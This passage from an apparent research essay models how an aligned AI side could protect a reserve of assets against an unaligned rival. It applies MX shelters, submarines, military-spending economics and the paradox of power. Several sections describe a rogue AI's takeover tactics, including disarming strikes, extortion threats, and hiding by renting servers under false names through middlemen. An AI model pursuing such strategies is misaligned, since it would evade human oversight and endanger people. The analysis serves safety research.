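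American prices give a rough estimate of the attacker's cost per warhead. Soule and Davison put the cost of 5,500 extra shelters at up to $14 billion. If the first 5,500 cost about as much, the other $21 billion of the original bill went on missiles, or nearly $7 million for each of their 3,100 warheads. At that price, the Soviets would have lost a race to build new missiles, because the Americans could have offset each extra warhead for about $3 million.

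The $7 million is probably too high, though, since it includes the cost of designing the missile and running the system for over a decade. The Soviets could also have fitted more warheads to missiles they already had, which would have been the better choice if each added warhead cost less than about $1.4 million. So it isn't clear whether the ratio was above or below 1.

The Americans could have improved the ratio by adding defences. An interceptor that can stop one warhead need only protect the shelter with the missile in it. Since the attacker doesn't know which of the 23 shelters that is, it has to aim two warheads at each instead of one. One interceptor therefore makes the attacker use 23 more warheads, provided that the attacker can't work out where the interceptor is. Soule and Davison thought defences might be cheaper than more shelters if the Soviets built up massively, but a treaty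 banned such defences.

The United States could have afforded the shelters even against the largest Soviet force in the table. They would have cost $63 billion, spread over about two decades, which was about 2% of the country's 1980 GDP of around $2.9 trillion.

President Reagan dropped the plan in October 1981 anyway. Zwart (2012) attributes the MX's fate to many pressures, including rivalry between the armed services, arms control and the administration's fights with Congress. The programme shrank to 50 missiles in existing silos, which were as vulnerable as before. An aligned AI whose owners had to approve its reserve might face similar pressures, particularly if the owners lived next to the shelters.

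### Submarines and the size of the ocean

The ocean hides a missile submarine for free, so the submarine doesn't need another shelter each time the enemy adds a warhead. Winter-Levy points out that an enemy would have to search tens of millions of square miles, that radar hardly works through seawater, and that submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another underwater.

To destroy submarines without finding them first, an attacker would have to bombard all the ocean where they might be. Even if one warhead could sink every submarine within five miles, covering ten million square miles would take over 120,000 warheads, about ten times as many as exist in the world. An attacker with 5,000 warheads would therefore gain very little by doubling its arsenal.

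Submarines are expensive, however, and take up roughly half of what the United States spends on strategic delivery systems. The country has 14 missile submarines and usually keeps eight to ten at sea. Some are always in port, where they are easy targets. If only two thirds of the fleet would survive a surprise attack, the country must buy three submarines for every two that survive. But that ratio stays the same as the enemy's arsenal grows.

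Submarines also provide protection sooner than shelters. In its chapter on arms control, the Office of Technology Assessment judged that putting MX missiles on small submarines would have made many of the missiles safe almost as soon as the first submarine entered service. Shelters would have protected very little until there were thousands of them.

The danger for submarines is a breakthrough in detection. If an attacker could narrow its search from ten million square miles to a hundred thousand, it would need about 1,300 warheads instead of 120,000. A country that relied on shelters would see the threat build up one warhead at a time and could respond, whereas one that relied on submarines might learn that its entire fleet had become vulnerable in a single year, or might never learn it.

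### Whether AI could find the hidden forces

AI might produce such a breakthrough. In Rodriguez's interview, Winter-Levy suggests that machine learning could combine data from thousands of sensors and detect traces of submarines that people would miss, perhaps helped by underwater drones on continuous patrol. Missiles on trucks may be easier to find. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, where anyone can photograph them to train a recognition system.

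But hiding often takes fewer resources than seeking. Lalwani mentions dummy launchers and nets over roads, which give the seeker more vehicles to track and less confidence in each sighting. Winter-Levy adds that a navy can play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, and that driving launchers faster greatly enlarges the area where they could be. Much of this requires no advanced technology, so a side that had fallen behind could still do it. This is a reason to expect the resources needed for hiding to grow more slowly than the rival's capabilities.

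For Winter-Levy, the critical question is whether AI improves faster than states can adapt. If it does, an arsenal that used to be safe will be vulnerable for periods. States would notice if a rival filled the ocean with sensors, but they might not notice if it got much better at analysing data it already had. An aligned side that waited for signs of danger before enlarging its reserve might therefore wait too long. To avoid this, it would have to build in some margin from the start, which raises the one-off cost but needn't make it compound.

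Both guests doubt that a state would dare to strike first, even with excellent intelligence. Nobody can rehearse a first strike, a president might not believe an AI that claimed to have found every Chinese warhead, and a single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. These are good reasons to expect restraint from governments. An unaligned AI couldn't rehearse either, but it might trust its own analysis more than a president would, and it wouldn't answer to voters.

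Delaney thinks that even an early superintelligence would probably fail to disable a whole nuclear arsenal, and that dozens of warheads might survive. A few dozen warheads would be plenty for a deterrent, but a few dozen chips would be almost useless for rebuilding an economy. Delaney also notes that computing power is currently very centralised and fairly easy to sabotage or destroy, and that protecting it would take a lot of time and money. The aligned side's first reserve might be expensive simply because today's data centres were not designed to survive a war.

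In space, distance might protect the aligned side as the ocean protects submarines. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed that there is about an 80% chance that space favours defenders. If holding a star system requires fewer resources than capturing it, x is below 1, and even a side that starts with no lead can protect what it has without losing share to a rival that spends its own resources on attack.

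The same commenter raised the danger of "vacuum decay". Physicists have speculated that empty space might not be fully stable, so that a disturbance in one place could set off a decay that spreads at close to the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. If a small group could trigger this deliberately, hiding or hardening a reserve would not protect it. The aligned side would have to police every place from which someone might do it, which would take more resources as more space was settled.

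## Whether hardened and duplicated assets are really idle

A reserve that has to grow with the rival may still cost little if its assets keep working. The pessimist's formula assumes that they earn nothing, which is true of switched-off chips but not of a buried data centre.

### Hardening as a surcharge

Suppose hardening adds a fraction q to the price of every asset. The aligned side still earns rA a year on its working assets, A, but the money now buys only rA / (1 + q) of new ones. It therefore grows at the rate r / (1 + q), whereas a side with an idle reserve grows at (1 − h)r. The two rates are equal when

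h = q / (1 + q).

A 10% surcharge for protection slows growth as much as leaving 9.1% of all assets idle. The second figure is lower because it is a share of the total cost, including protection. The table applies the formula to a race of 44 doublings against a rival that hardens nothing.

| Surcharge on every asset (q) | Equivalent reserve share (h) | Final share, starting from 99% | Final share, starting from 50% |
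| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.0% | 98.7% | 42.5% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 95.9% | 19.0% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 86.1% | 5.9% |
| 25% | 20% | 18.2% | 0.2% |

Hardening everything is ruinous for a side without a large lead, unless the surcharge is tiny. But if it works, it saves everything, whereas an idle reserve that costs the same would save only a small part. A side that needs only a core of assets to survive can harden just those. If hardening 5% of its assets raises their price by a fifth, the average surcharge across all its assets is 1%. A side that started level would then finish with about 42% of the total, compared with 18% if it had left the same 5% idle. Hardening an asset is cheaper than leaving it idle unless the protection costs more than the asset itself.

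Protecting weapons can cost close to that much. The shelters in the MX plan would have added about two thirds to the cost of the missiles. Data centres may be cheaper to protect because much of their cost is chips, which cost the same wherever they are. If chips made up 60% of the cost of a data centre, doubling the cost of everything else would add 40% to the total. The redesign of the Emirates' AI campus after the Iranian attacks may eventually provide a real figure for the added cost.

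Digging also takes time, which is expensive when growth is fast. The assets that start working today are the ones their owner paid for some time ago, when it was smaller and had less to invest. If the delay is τ years, the growth rate g satisfies

g = re^(−gτ).

Suppose a rival's assets double every year and its new data centres start working as soon as it pays for them. If hardening delays the aligned side's data centres by three months, the aligned side grows 14% more slowly than its rival, even if the hardening is free. If both sides already need a year to build anything, the extra three months makes the aligned side grow 9% more slowly. In an economy that grows at 3% a year, the same delay would make growth less than 1% slower. A side in a fast race might therefore do better with protection it can add to a data centre already in use, such as air defences, even if a tunnel would protect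 better.

### Copies and spares

The cost of duplication depends almost entirely on what the owner duplicates. Copies of an AI's weights barely affect growth, but a spare chip or power station costs as much as the original. One idle spare for every ten working chips is a 10% surcharge. One chip in eleven is then idle, so the equivalent reserve share is again 9.1%.

An owner with many sites can share spares between them. Suppose it has N equal sites and wants to keep its full output after losing any k of them. The remaining N − k sites must be able to do the work of all N, so the owner needs spare capacity of k / (N − k) for each unit in normal use. Putting this ratio into the formula for the reserve share gives k/N, the fraction of sites the owner is prepared to lose. Protecting against the loss of one site means leaving half of total capacity idle with two sites, but only a twentieth with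 twenty.

This arithmetic suits a company that expects an occasional fire or drone attack, but it is less useful in planning for a disarming strike, which would hit as many sites as possible at once. An owner who wanted to keep operating normally after losing 90% of its sites would have to leave 90% of its capacity unused.

After a strike, the aligned side needs only enough to rebuild or retaliate, not enough to carry on as normal. If it spreads its assets across twenty sites, it can therefore run them all at full capacity, with no idle spares, and accept being smaller if it loses some. The only surcharge is for whatever makes twenty small sites less efficient than one large one, such as extra guards, longer cables and more power connections. Dispersal is probably the cheapest protection for physical assets, as long as the attacker can't reach every site at the same time.

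### Reserves that work until their owner needs them

A hidden reserve could also do useful work. If a reserve of size h produces a fraction u of what ordinary assets would, it slows growth only as much as an idle reserve of size (1 − u)h. For example, a 5% reserve that is 80% as productive as ordinary assets slows growth as much as an idle 1% reserve. Research and training runs would suit a hidden data centre better than serving customers, because they need less contact with the outside world.

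Working chips are easier to find than idle ones because they draw a lot of power and give off heat, and because someone has to deliver replacements and carry the results out. The owner has to decide whether the extra output is worth the greater risk of being found.

Suppose the aligned side wants assets worth 5% of its total to survive a strike. If it keeps the reserve switched off, the rival finds and destroys a tenth of it, so the reserve must be 5.6% of total assets. If it runs the reserve at 80% productivity, the rival finds and destroys half, so the reserve must be 10%. But the working reserve loses only a fifth of its output, so it slows growth only as much as an idle reserve of 2%. With these numbers, the working reserve slows growth less than the switched-off one unless the rival can find more than about 82% of it.

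This calculation is weak because it treats the fraction found as known. A rival that learned to recognise one hidden data centre from its power consumption might quickly recognise all of them. An even chance of losing the whole reserve is much worse than a certain loss of half, because the owner can make up for the certain loss by having twice as much. So it would make sense to leave at least a small part of the reserve switched off, or to hide different parts in different ways.

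### A model of military spending and growth

If protection slows growth by taking resources away from investment, countries with a heavier military burden should grow more slowly. *The Economics of War* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes this effect with a simple "AK" model, in which output equals the capital stock, K, multiplied by a productivity term, A. As in the pessimist's formula, growth depends directly on the share of output that the economy reinvests.

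The military takes a fraction m of output, and the economy invests a fraction s of what is left. A fraction δ of the capital wears out each year. The growth rate is therefore

g(m) = −δ + s(1 − m)A.

In Chakraborty's baseline, s is 20%, δ is 5% and A is 0.3. Without a military, the economy grows at 1% a year. A military burden of 3% lowers this to 0.82%.

The burden is only 3% of output, but it takes away 18% of the growth. That happens because wear and tear uses up most of the investment. Without a military, the economy adds new capital worth 6% of the existing stock each year, and five of those six points only replace what has worn out. The military's 3% comes off all six points, but the whole loss falls on the one point that makes the economy bigger. The equivalent reserve share is

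h = m × sA / (sA − δ),

which in this case is six times m.

Wear matters much less in an economy that doubles every year. With the same δ, it must add new capital worth 105% of its stock each year, and only five of those 105 points replace worn-out capital. The equivalent reserve share is then 1.05 times m, so a 3% burden acts like a 3.15% reserve. Even if 30% of the capital wore out each year, as it might if most of it were chips, the same burden would act like a 3.9% reserve. An aligned side in a fast race would therefore lose a much smaller fraction of its growth to a given burden than a slow-growing country does. But it would go through many more doublings in the same time, so the loss could still add up.

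Chakraborty then lets military spending improve technology, as it did with radar and nuclear power. Productivity becomes A(m) = A₀(1 + φm − χm²), where m is the military burden and A₀ is the productivity of an economy without a military. The φ term represents the benefits of military research, and the χ term represents the harm from an oversized military, such as drawing scientists away from more useful work. With φ at 5 and χ at 60, growth peaks at 1.4% a year when the military burden is about 3.2%. Above about 6.6%, the economy grows more slowly than it would with no military.

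The model illustrates how protection might add more to growth than it takes away, but it doesn't show that this happens in practice, or that a 3% burden is good for growth. Chakraborty says the values of φ and χ were chosen to produce a plausible hump and are not estimates. If φ were 2, the best burden would be 0.8%, and if it were 10, the best burden would be 7%. If it were 1 or less, any military spending would slow growth.

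Its treatment of war is more useful. Chakraborty imagines the United States in a major conflict that raises its military burden from 3.5% to 7% of GDP and destroys 1% of its capital every year. Growth falls from about 3.5% to 2.4%, almost entirely because of the destruction. The extra spending alone would lower growth by only about 0.1 percentage points. These numbers also depend on the chosen φ and χ, and the model doesn't let military spending reduce the destruction, which is the purpose of a hardened reserve.

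### What the data on military spending show

Researchers have looked for a link between military spending and growth for half a century and have not agreed on whether it is positive or negative. *Military Expenditure and Economic Growth* (Simpartl, 2024) combines 405 estimates from 67 studies. To make them comparable, it converts each one into a partial correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely military spending and growth move together after allowing for other factors.

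The average correlation between military spending and growth was slightly negative. Researchers and journals may prefer to publish striking results, so Simpartl corrected for this with ten methods, which gave averages between −0.107 and −0.052. By a common standard in growth research, a correlation has to be at least 0.104 in size to matter economically, and only one of the ten averages was that large. At most, military spending accounts for about 1% of the differences in growth that other factors leave unexplained.

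That is weaker evidence that military spending is harmless than it seems. A comparable 2012 analysis found an average of 0.056, similar in size but positive. Simpartl attributes the change mainly to newer studies, whose average is −0.147. Military budgets can also depend on conditions that affect growth. A country that expects a war may spend more on its army and attract less investment, which would make military spending look harmful. A country that grows quickly can afford more weapons, which could bias the estimates the other way.

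The larger difficulty is that an effect too small to notice in national data can still be decisive in a long race. In the simple version of Chakraborty's model, a 3% burden lowers annual growth by less than 0.2 percentage points. That would be hard to see because national growth rates differ by several points for many reasons. Yet a reserve share of 3%, held over 44 doublings, would reduce the aligned side's relative size by 60%. Today's economies have never gone through close to 44 doublings, so the data can't rule out such a loss.

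In *Guns and Growth*, a report for the Kiel Institute, Ilzetzki (2025) is more optimistic about the cost of rearmament. After the Cold War, many people expected a "peace dividend", with countries growing faster as they spent less on their militaries. American military spending fell from 8% of GDP in the 1960s to less than 4%, and the EU's from 5% to below 1.5%, but growth slowed in both places over the same period. This suggests that other causes of growth matter much more, though Ilzetzki acknowledges it doesn't show that military spending helps growth.

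Ilzetzki conservatively estimates that raising Europe's defence spending from 2% to 3.5% of GDP would increase GDP by 0.9% to 1.5% in the short run. Each extra euro of defence spending would then add between 60 cents and a euro to output, so the rest of the economy would give up at most 40 cents. The result would be worse if governments raised taxes instead of borrowing. An economy can only expand like this if it has people and factories that could be producing more. An AI economy in which every chip was already in use would have little slack, so the aligned side would have to give up something else for nearly every dollar it spent on bunkers.

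The long-run benefits might carry over better. Ilzetzki estimates that a temporary rise in military spending of 1% of GDP could raise long-run productivity by a quarter of a percent. Part of this gain would come from research and part from learning by doing, as producers become more efficient with practice. American aircraft factories and shipyards improved greatly this way during the Second World War. An aligned side that built thousands of similar underground data centres would probably also learn to build them more cheaply, so its surcharge would fall as the race went on.

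Military research can also encourage companies to do more research. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) studied industries across the rich countries of the OECD and individual French firms. Governments may give research money to industries that are already doing well, which makes it hard to tell whether the money helps. To address this, Moretti and colleagues used predicted changes in defence research, which depend more on military needs than on how an industry is doing. They found that public money increased private research instead of replacing it, and raised productivity as a result.

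Neither finding is a strong argument that reserves pay for themselves, because the aligned side could fund the research without building the bunkers. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) estimate that American government research outside defence has brought returns of 140% to 210% since the Second World War, so research doesn't have to be military to be worth doing. The research counts as a benefit of the reserve only if the aligned side wouldn't have funded it otherwise. That is plausible for a government that finds it easier to get money for defence than for science, but a well-run AI wouldn't have that problem. Moretti and colleagues also found that research in one country encourages research in the same industry abroad, so in a race some of the benefit would go to the rival.

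### The Soviet burden

The Soviet Union is the standard example of a country that spent too much on its military. *Gorbachev's Economy*, a 1988 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, put military demands at as much as 17% of national output, several times the American share today. It also reported that growth averaged 4% a year between 1969 and 1975 but only 2% over the following decade. If a 17% burden reduced consumption and investment equally, and the effect compounded over 44 doublings, even a 99% majority would lose its lead.

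But Allen, in *Rise and decline of the Soviet economy*, finds that output grew by more than 5% a year from 1928 to 1970, and that growth then slowed dramatically. The Soviet Union had a large military for most of that time, so something else must have changed to cause the slowdown.

Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, found that Soviet growth between 1960 and 1989 was the worst in the world for a country with its levels of investment and education. They thought military spending had "modestly contributed" to this, though they had called the evidence for it tentative in an earlier working paper. They attributed the poor growth mostly to the difficulty of replacing workers with machines. The Soviet Union kept adding machines faster than it added workers, and each new machine was less useful than the last.

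The details of this explanation are shaky. Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found an error in the statistical work and showed that, once it was corrected, Soviet productivity growth fell sharply over time instead of holding steady. Easterly and Fischer (2008), in *Reply to Brendan Beare*, accepted the criticism but reported that they still found, using a modified model, that machines had been poor substitutes for workers.

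If that is right, the Soviet record makes military spending look less harmful than it would be in an AI economy. When extra machines add little to output, a country loses little growth by building tanks instead. In an economy that doesn't need human workers, every tank takes the place of machines that would have built more machines. The Soviet Union may have sustained its military spending for so long partly because the resources it diverted wouldn't have done much good elsewhere.

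### What a delay costs an AI company

AI companies have started to give up some speed for security, although on a much smaller scale. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic, the AI company he leads, had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

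The real loss may be much smaller. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which found that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a seventeenth of the delay's length. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The estimate is so low because Anthropic's other research continues. Its researchers can still run smaller experiments and look for better training methods, with help from the models they already have. Chips that would have been used for pretraining can do other work. When the big run starts, the researchers can apply what they have learned in the meantime, so the new model should be somewhat better than it would have been in November. If everything sat idle for six weeks, the company would lose the full six weeks.

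Other costs could be larger than the delay. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Those researchers would otherwise have helped keep progress going during the delay.

Delays also set progress back more when they interrupt the process by which AI improves itself. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable new model to help build its successors. Lifland estimates that applying this to every small improvement from January 2027 would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. If it kept to this throughout, the same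 milestones would be delayed by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. So a waiting period a third as long as the pretraining delay would set progress back several times as much, because it would recur with every new model.

These estimates concern when AI reaches certain abilities, while a reserve affects how many assets a side owns, so they don't translate directly into a reserve share. They do suggest that the growth lost depends on which assets the owner holds back. An aligned side that needed a few chips for its reserve could take them from its least valuable work and lose less growth than the pessimist's formula predicts.

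That saving gets smaller as the reserve grows, because the owner runs out of unimportant work to give up. It also shrinks over time. Researchers can make good use of six weeks without a pretraining run, but if the company never trained another large model, they would eventually have little left to improve. Anthropic could also use its chips for other work during the delay, which wouldn't be possible with chips in a sealed vault.

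## Whether the unaligned rival must hold back as much

Even an idle reserve doesn't slow the aligned side's growth relative to its rival's if the rival has to keep an equally large one. The pessimist's formula assumes that the rival keeps none.

### The difference between the two reserves

Call the aligned side's reserve share hₐ and the rival's hᵣ, and suppose that both sides earn the same return, r, on their working assets. The aligned side grows at (1 − hₐ)r and the rival at (1 − hᵣ)r. Over n doublings, the ratio of aligned to rival assets is therefore multiplied by

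2^(−(hₐ − hᵣ)n).

If both sides hold the same share in reserve, the exponent is zero and the ratio never changes. Otherwise, the change depends only on the difference between the shares. If the aligned side keeps 8% in reserve and the rival keeps 5%, the ratio falls to 0.4 of its starting value over 44 doublings, exactly as if the aligned side had kept 3% and the rival none. An aligned side that started with 99% would finish with 97.5%, and one that started with 50% would finish with 28.6%. If the reserve shares were swapped, the aligned side that started with 50% would finish with 71.4%.

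Holding back 5% slows the rival, and so the race. Each doubling period here is the time a side would need to double if it reinvested everything, and in 44 of these periods the rival doubles only about 42 times. If the race went on until the rival had doubled 44 times, the level side would finish with 27.6%, so the delay makes little difference.

### Why the aligned side may need more

The aligned side has people to protect, a problem Christiano calls human fragility and lists as the fourth of eleven failures. An AI that works for humans will try to keep them alive, partly because they are still working out what they want and must be alive to tell it. A rival whose only goal is paperclips could get ahead by threatening to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people depend on. Christiano thinks that, at worst, putting some humans in cold storage and reviving them later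 would be workable, though most people would hate this and he is almost sure it won't be necessary.

A shelter might not be enough, because an attacker could also try to change what people want. If an AI's goal is whatever its owner wants, someone who can manipulate the owner can redirect the AI. The owner could talk to others only under tight controls, but Christiano expects people to find that harder to accept than physical isolation.

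Protecting people need not cause a compounding loss, since the number of people doesn't double whenever the economy does. If protection took 3% of the aligned side's growth in the first year and the resources it required never rose, an aligned side that started with a 50% share would still finish with 49.2%. It would finish with 28.6% only if those resources grew as fast as the economy, which might happen if the rival kept finding new ways to kill people.

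The seventh failure Christiano describes involves threats. He imagines a world in which 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another, and the 1% threaten to destroy everything unless they get an even split. The majority can't credibly make the same threat, because it would be giving up 99% of the world to deny its rival 1%. Christiano isn't sure how serious the problem is, but he can imagine it being a big deal.

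A reserve would make it easier for the majority to refuse the rival's demands. Without one, a majority that cared only about its expected share would do better to give in if it thought the rival was more than 49% likely to carry out its threat. A reserve that let the majority recover to a 40% share would raise that threshold to 83%. The rival needs no such reserve, but it must keep its doomsday weapon safe.

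The eighth failure is recklessness. An agent that doesn't care whether the world survives can use productive but dangerous methods that others refuse. If a technology makes its user grow 5% faster but has a 1% chance per doubling of killing everyone, the world has a 64% chance of surviving 44 doublings. If it does survive, an aligned side that started level and refused the technology has 17.9% of the total. That is the same share as if it had kept a 5% reserve, and no reserve would have protected it from the accident.

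Christiano doubts that recklessness matters much, because he thinks it is far easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident. Wei Dai pointed out in the comments that some people might want to cause extinction, for example to end suffering, and could build AIs that share this goal. Christiano agreed that anyone who wants a barren universe has an advantage.

The aligned side may also have moral objections to some ways of acquiring resources. Dai suggested that the most profitable strategy might involve running huge numbers of suffering digital minds, or that a rival might include some in its strategy just to stop others from copying it. Christiano wasn't sure the second was possible, but he accepted that strong preferences about how to acquire resources would probably break the strategy-stealing assumption, unless the majority agreed to crush anyone without such preferences.

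### A rival that doesn't mind losing everything

The insurance formula suits an owner for whom losing everything is infinitely bad. An AI that values every paperclip equally would try to maximise its average wealth instead. If a strike comes with probability p and working assets otherwise multiply by G, as before, the average growth factor for a side with reserve share h is

(1 − p)G − h[(1 − p)G − 1].

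As long as (1 − p)G is above 1, every unit held in reserve lowers this average, so the AI should keep none. If assets double each period, it should keep a reserve only when the risk of a strike exceeds 50% per doubling. A rival with locust-like values would presumably make the same choice.

Being small pushes the rival in the same direction even if it cares about its share of the world. While that share is around 1%, it rises almost in proportion to the rival's wealth, so whatever maximises its average wealth also nearly maximises its average share.

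Unaligned AIs that hold nothing back often fail, but there may be more than one of them. If a hundred of them independently ran a 2% risk of failure per doubling, about 41 would survive all 44 doublings, and the aligned side would have to deal with those survivors at the end.

### What it costs to be hunted

The 50% threshold is high, but a rogue AI might face that much risk if a whole society were looking for it. It would then need a reserve even if it valued every paperclip equally. *The Politics of Asymmetric Conflict*, a study of how weak forces fight strong ones, observes that insurgents must stay hard to attack and that their methods depend on where they are. Some hide among a supportive population, and others in the anonymity of a city. North Vietnamese forces on the Ho Chi Minh Trail relied on mountains, forests and outside supplies.

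A hidden AI would probably most resemble the insurgents in the city. It could rent servers under false names, spread its work over many small sites and buy chips through middlemen. These methods are inefficient because middlemen charge fees, small sites cost more to run than large ones, and an AI in hiding can't sue a supplier who cheats it.

If hiding lowers the rival's return by a fraction d, the rival grows at (1 − d)(1 − hᵣ)r. In the example where the aligned side holds 8% in reserve and the rival holds 5%, hiding has to lower the rival's return by only a little over 3% to cancel the aligned side's disadvantage. If hiding lowered it by 20%, the rival would grow as slowly as if it kept 24% of its assets idle, and an aligned side that started with equal assets would finish with more than 99% of the total.

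The rival may also need a larger reserve in proportion to its size. Christiano notes that values carried out by machines depend on a lot of complex infrastructure, which could be more or less of a weakness than people's dependence on ecosystems. Humans lived without electricity for most of their history, but an AI can't run without it. If the smallest reserve that could rebuild an AI's infrastructure took 0.1% of the world's resources, a majority that owned 99% of those resources would have to set aside about 0.1% of its share, while a rival that owned the other 1% would have to set aside 10%.

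These handicaps last only as long as the rival has to hide. If hiding reduced its return by 20% over a period in which it could otherwise have doubled ten times, it would double only eight times and end up a quarter of the size it could have been. Once it came into the open, it would fall no further behind. It might not need to hide much, since an AI that passed itself off as an ordinary company could use open markets and courts like everyone else.

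### Stopping the rival

A majority that can stop its rival, as Christiano expects, doesn't have to outgrow it. He also thinks coordination could deal with some of the failures on his list. The aligned side could then spend its money on finding unaligned AIs and shutting them down, and might not need a reserve.

Policing costs money too, though. In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) argue that economists have badly neglected the cost of fighting, guarding, suing and lobbying, which they think is far greater than the cost of the tax and tariff distortions economists usually study. Enforcing property rights is expensive even where property is fairly safe. But they think conflict would probably cost more without this enforcement, so the expense may well be worth it.

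Policing and reserves can partly replace each other. Under the insurance formula, policing that cut the risk from 2% to 0.5% per doubling would cut the best reserve from 4% to 1%. Even without other benefits, this would leave the aligned side better off if the policing took less than 3% of its growth. Policing would also prevent some strikes and force rivals to hide. It raises the aligned side's share whenever it slows the rival's growth more than the aligned side's own.

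Policing can't replace the reserve completely, because the rivals it misses are likely to be the best at hiding and may be the most dangerous. The majority also has to agree on whom to stop. Dai was less confident than Christiano that large groups can coordinate, especially across interstellar distances.

Whoever controls the police has an advantage in every later struggle, which makes that control worth fighting for. *Fighting against the odds* (Mehlum and Moene, 2005) models a contest in which the winner gains such an advantage. In simpler models, where the sides fight once over a fixed prize, a big gap in strength usually discourages fighting. In Mehlum and Moene's model, a larger advantage makes winning more valuable, and fighting can intensify as the two sides become more unequal. So a majority that built a powerful police force might give its rival a stronger reason to try to seize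 it.

### The paradox of power

The rival may put a larger fraction of its resources into conflict simply because it is poorer. *The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) argues that poorer or smaller combatants often gain on richer ones because they rationally fight harder. A poor side has less to gain from producing and more to gain from taking.

Heley (2022) sets out the equations in a reworking also called *The Paradox of Power*. Each side i divides its resources, Rᵢ, between production, Eᵢ, and fighting, Fᵢ. In the simplest version, total income is E₁ + E₂, and all of it goes into a common pool. Side 1's share of the pool is

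F₁^m / (F₁^m + F₂^m),

where m measures how decisive fighting is. If m is 1, a side that fights twice as hard as its opponent gets twice as much. If m is 2, it gets four times as much.

Take m = 1, and write R for the two sides' combined resources and F for their combined fighting effort. Side 1 gets F₁(R − F) / F. It stops adding to its fighting effort when the gain from a larger share no longer exceeds the income it gives up, which happens when F₂(R − F) = F₁F. The condition for side 2 is the same with F₁ and F₂ swapped. Both conditions can hold only if F₁ and F₂ are equal, and then each side puts R/4 into fighting, regardless of which is richer.

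If the sides start with 60 and 40 units, each spends 25 on fighting. This is 42% of the richer side's resources and 63% of the poorer side's. Together they produce 50 units and take 25 each, so the poorer side starts with 40% of the resources but gets 50% of the income.

A side with less than a quarter of the total resources can't put R/4 into fighting, so it puts in everything it has. Its share of income is then the square root of its share of resources. A rival with 1% of the world's resources would get 10% of the world's income. The table gives other cases.

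| Resources | Decisiveness (m) | Share richer side puts into fighting | Share poorer side puts into fighting | Poorer side's share of income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 to 40 | 1 | 42% | 63% | 50% |
| 75 to 25 | 1 | 33% | 100% | 50% |
| 90 to 10 | 1 | 24% | 100% | 32% |
| 99 to 1 | 1 | 9% | 100% | 10% |
| 99 to 1 | 2 | 6% | 100% | 3% |
| 99 to 1 | 4 | 3% | 100% | 0.9% |

Comparing the shares of assets that each side holds in reserve works only while neither side can seize much of what the other produces. A rival that puts everything into fighting holds back 100% of its assets from growth, so the comparison would favor the aligned side. In Hirshleifer's model, however, such a rival does well because it lives off what it takes.

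Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the model in 24 laboratory experiments with 279 subjects. The subjects mostly chose the selfish strategies that the model predicts, but they cooperated a little more than predicted, particularly when they played the same partner in every round.

### When the paradox fails

The last row of the table shows that a richer side can gain on a poorer one if fighting is decisive enough. With a lead of 99 to 1, this happens when m is above about 3.7. The formula favours the side that puts in more effort, but a surprise attack can succeed with much less effort than the victim spends on defence. A disarming strike may therefore not favour the richer side, even though it sounds very decisive.

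The model also assumes that wealth doesn't make anyone better at fighting. The university lecture *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* points out that this comes close to assuming the result. *Accumulation of individual fitness or wealth as a population game* (2017) sketches the opposite case, in which the richer party is more likely to win a fight. When the gap in wealth is wide, the poorer party always gives way and the richer one takes everything. Many animals avoid such fights by judging each other's strength first, which would be difficult with an AI in hiding.

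The outcome also depends on what the sides are fighting over. In the lecture, two nations compete for a prize that neither owns yet. They do equally well, however unequal their wealth, as long as the poorer nation's resources are worth at least a quarter of the prize. If both nations have less than that, each spends everything and gains in proportion to what it spent. The solar system's unclaimed resources would be worth vastly more than anything either side owned at the start of a scramble for them, so on these assumptions a lead of 99 to 1 would stay 99 to 1.

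Cruz and Torrens (2019), in *The paradox of power revisited*, find that the paradox holds for conflict within a group but not between groups. A rogue AI that competes for influence inside human institutions looks more like a rival within a group, while one with its own territory and factories looks more like a separate group. If the model carries over, the majority would have more to fear from the AI inside human institutions.

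Finally, the paradox depends on all output being open to capture. If the majority could put three quarters of its output beyond its rival's reach, the rival with 1% of the resources would get 5% of the income instead of 10%. The majority would also need to devote only 4 units to fighting instead of 9, and its own income would rise from 81 units to about 90, so it would be worth giving up as much as 9 units of income for the protection. The aligned side therefore has a reason to harden more of what it owns when a poor rival fights hard, even though the rival is holding back far more in proportion.

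### Which kind of failure this is

In a comment on Christiano's post, Lukas Finnveden sorted the ways strategy-stealing can fail into three groups. First, some goals make it easier to gather influence, for instance because it is easier to build an AI that pursues them. Second, Taylor's proof requires a zero-sum contest, but some real contests aren't zero-sum, so one side can gain by threatening to destroy things or by leaving safety work to others. Third, humans want things besides influence, such as staying alive.

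Finnveden puts human fragility in two groups. It makes gathering influence harder, because some values need living humans to interpret them, and people also want to survive for their own sake. Finnveden groups threats and recklessness with the contests that aren't zero-sum.

The paradox of power belongs there too, since fighting reduces total income. If a 99% majority split into 99 groups and each copied a rival that puts everything into fighting, the majority would keep 99% of the income by Taylor's theorem, but there would be no income because nobody would be producing anything. If the majority instead spends 9% of its resources on fighting, it gets only 90% of the income, but that share is worth 81 units.

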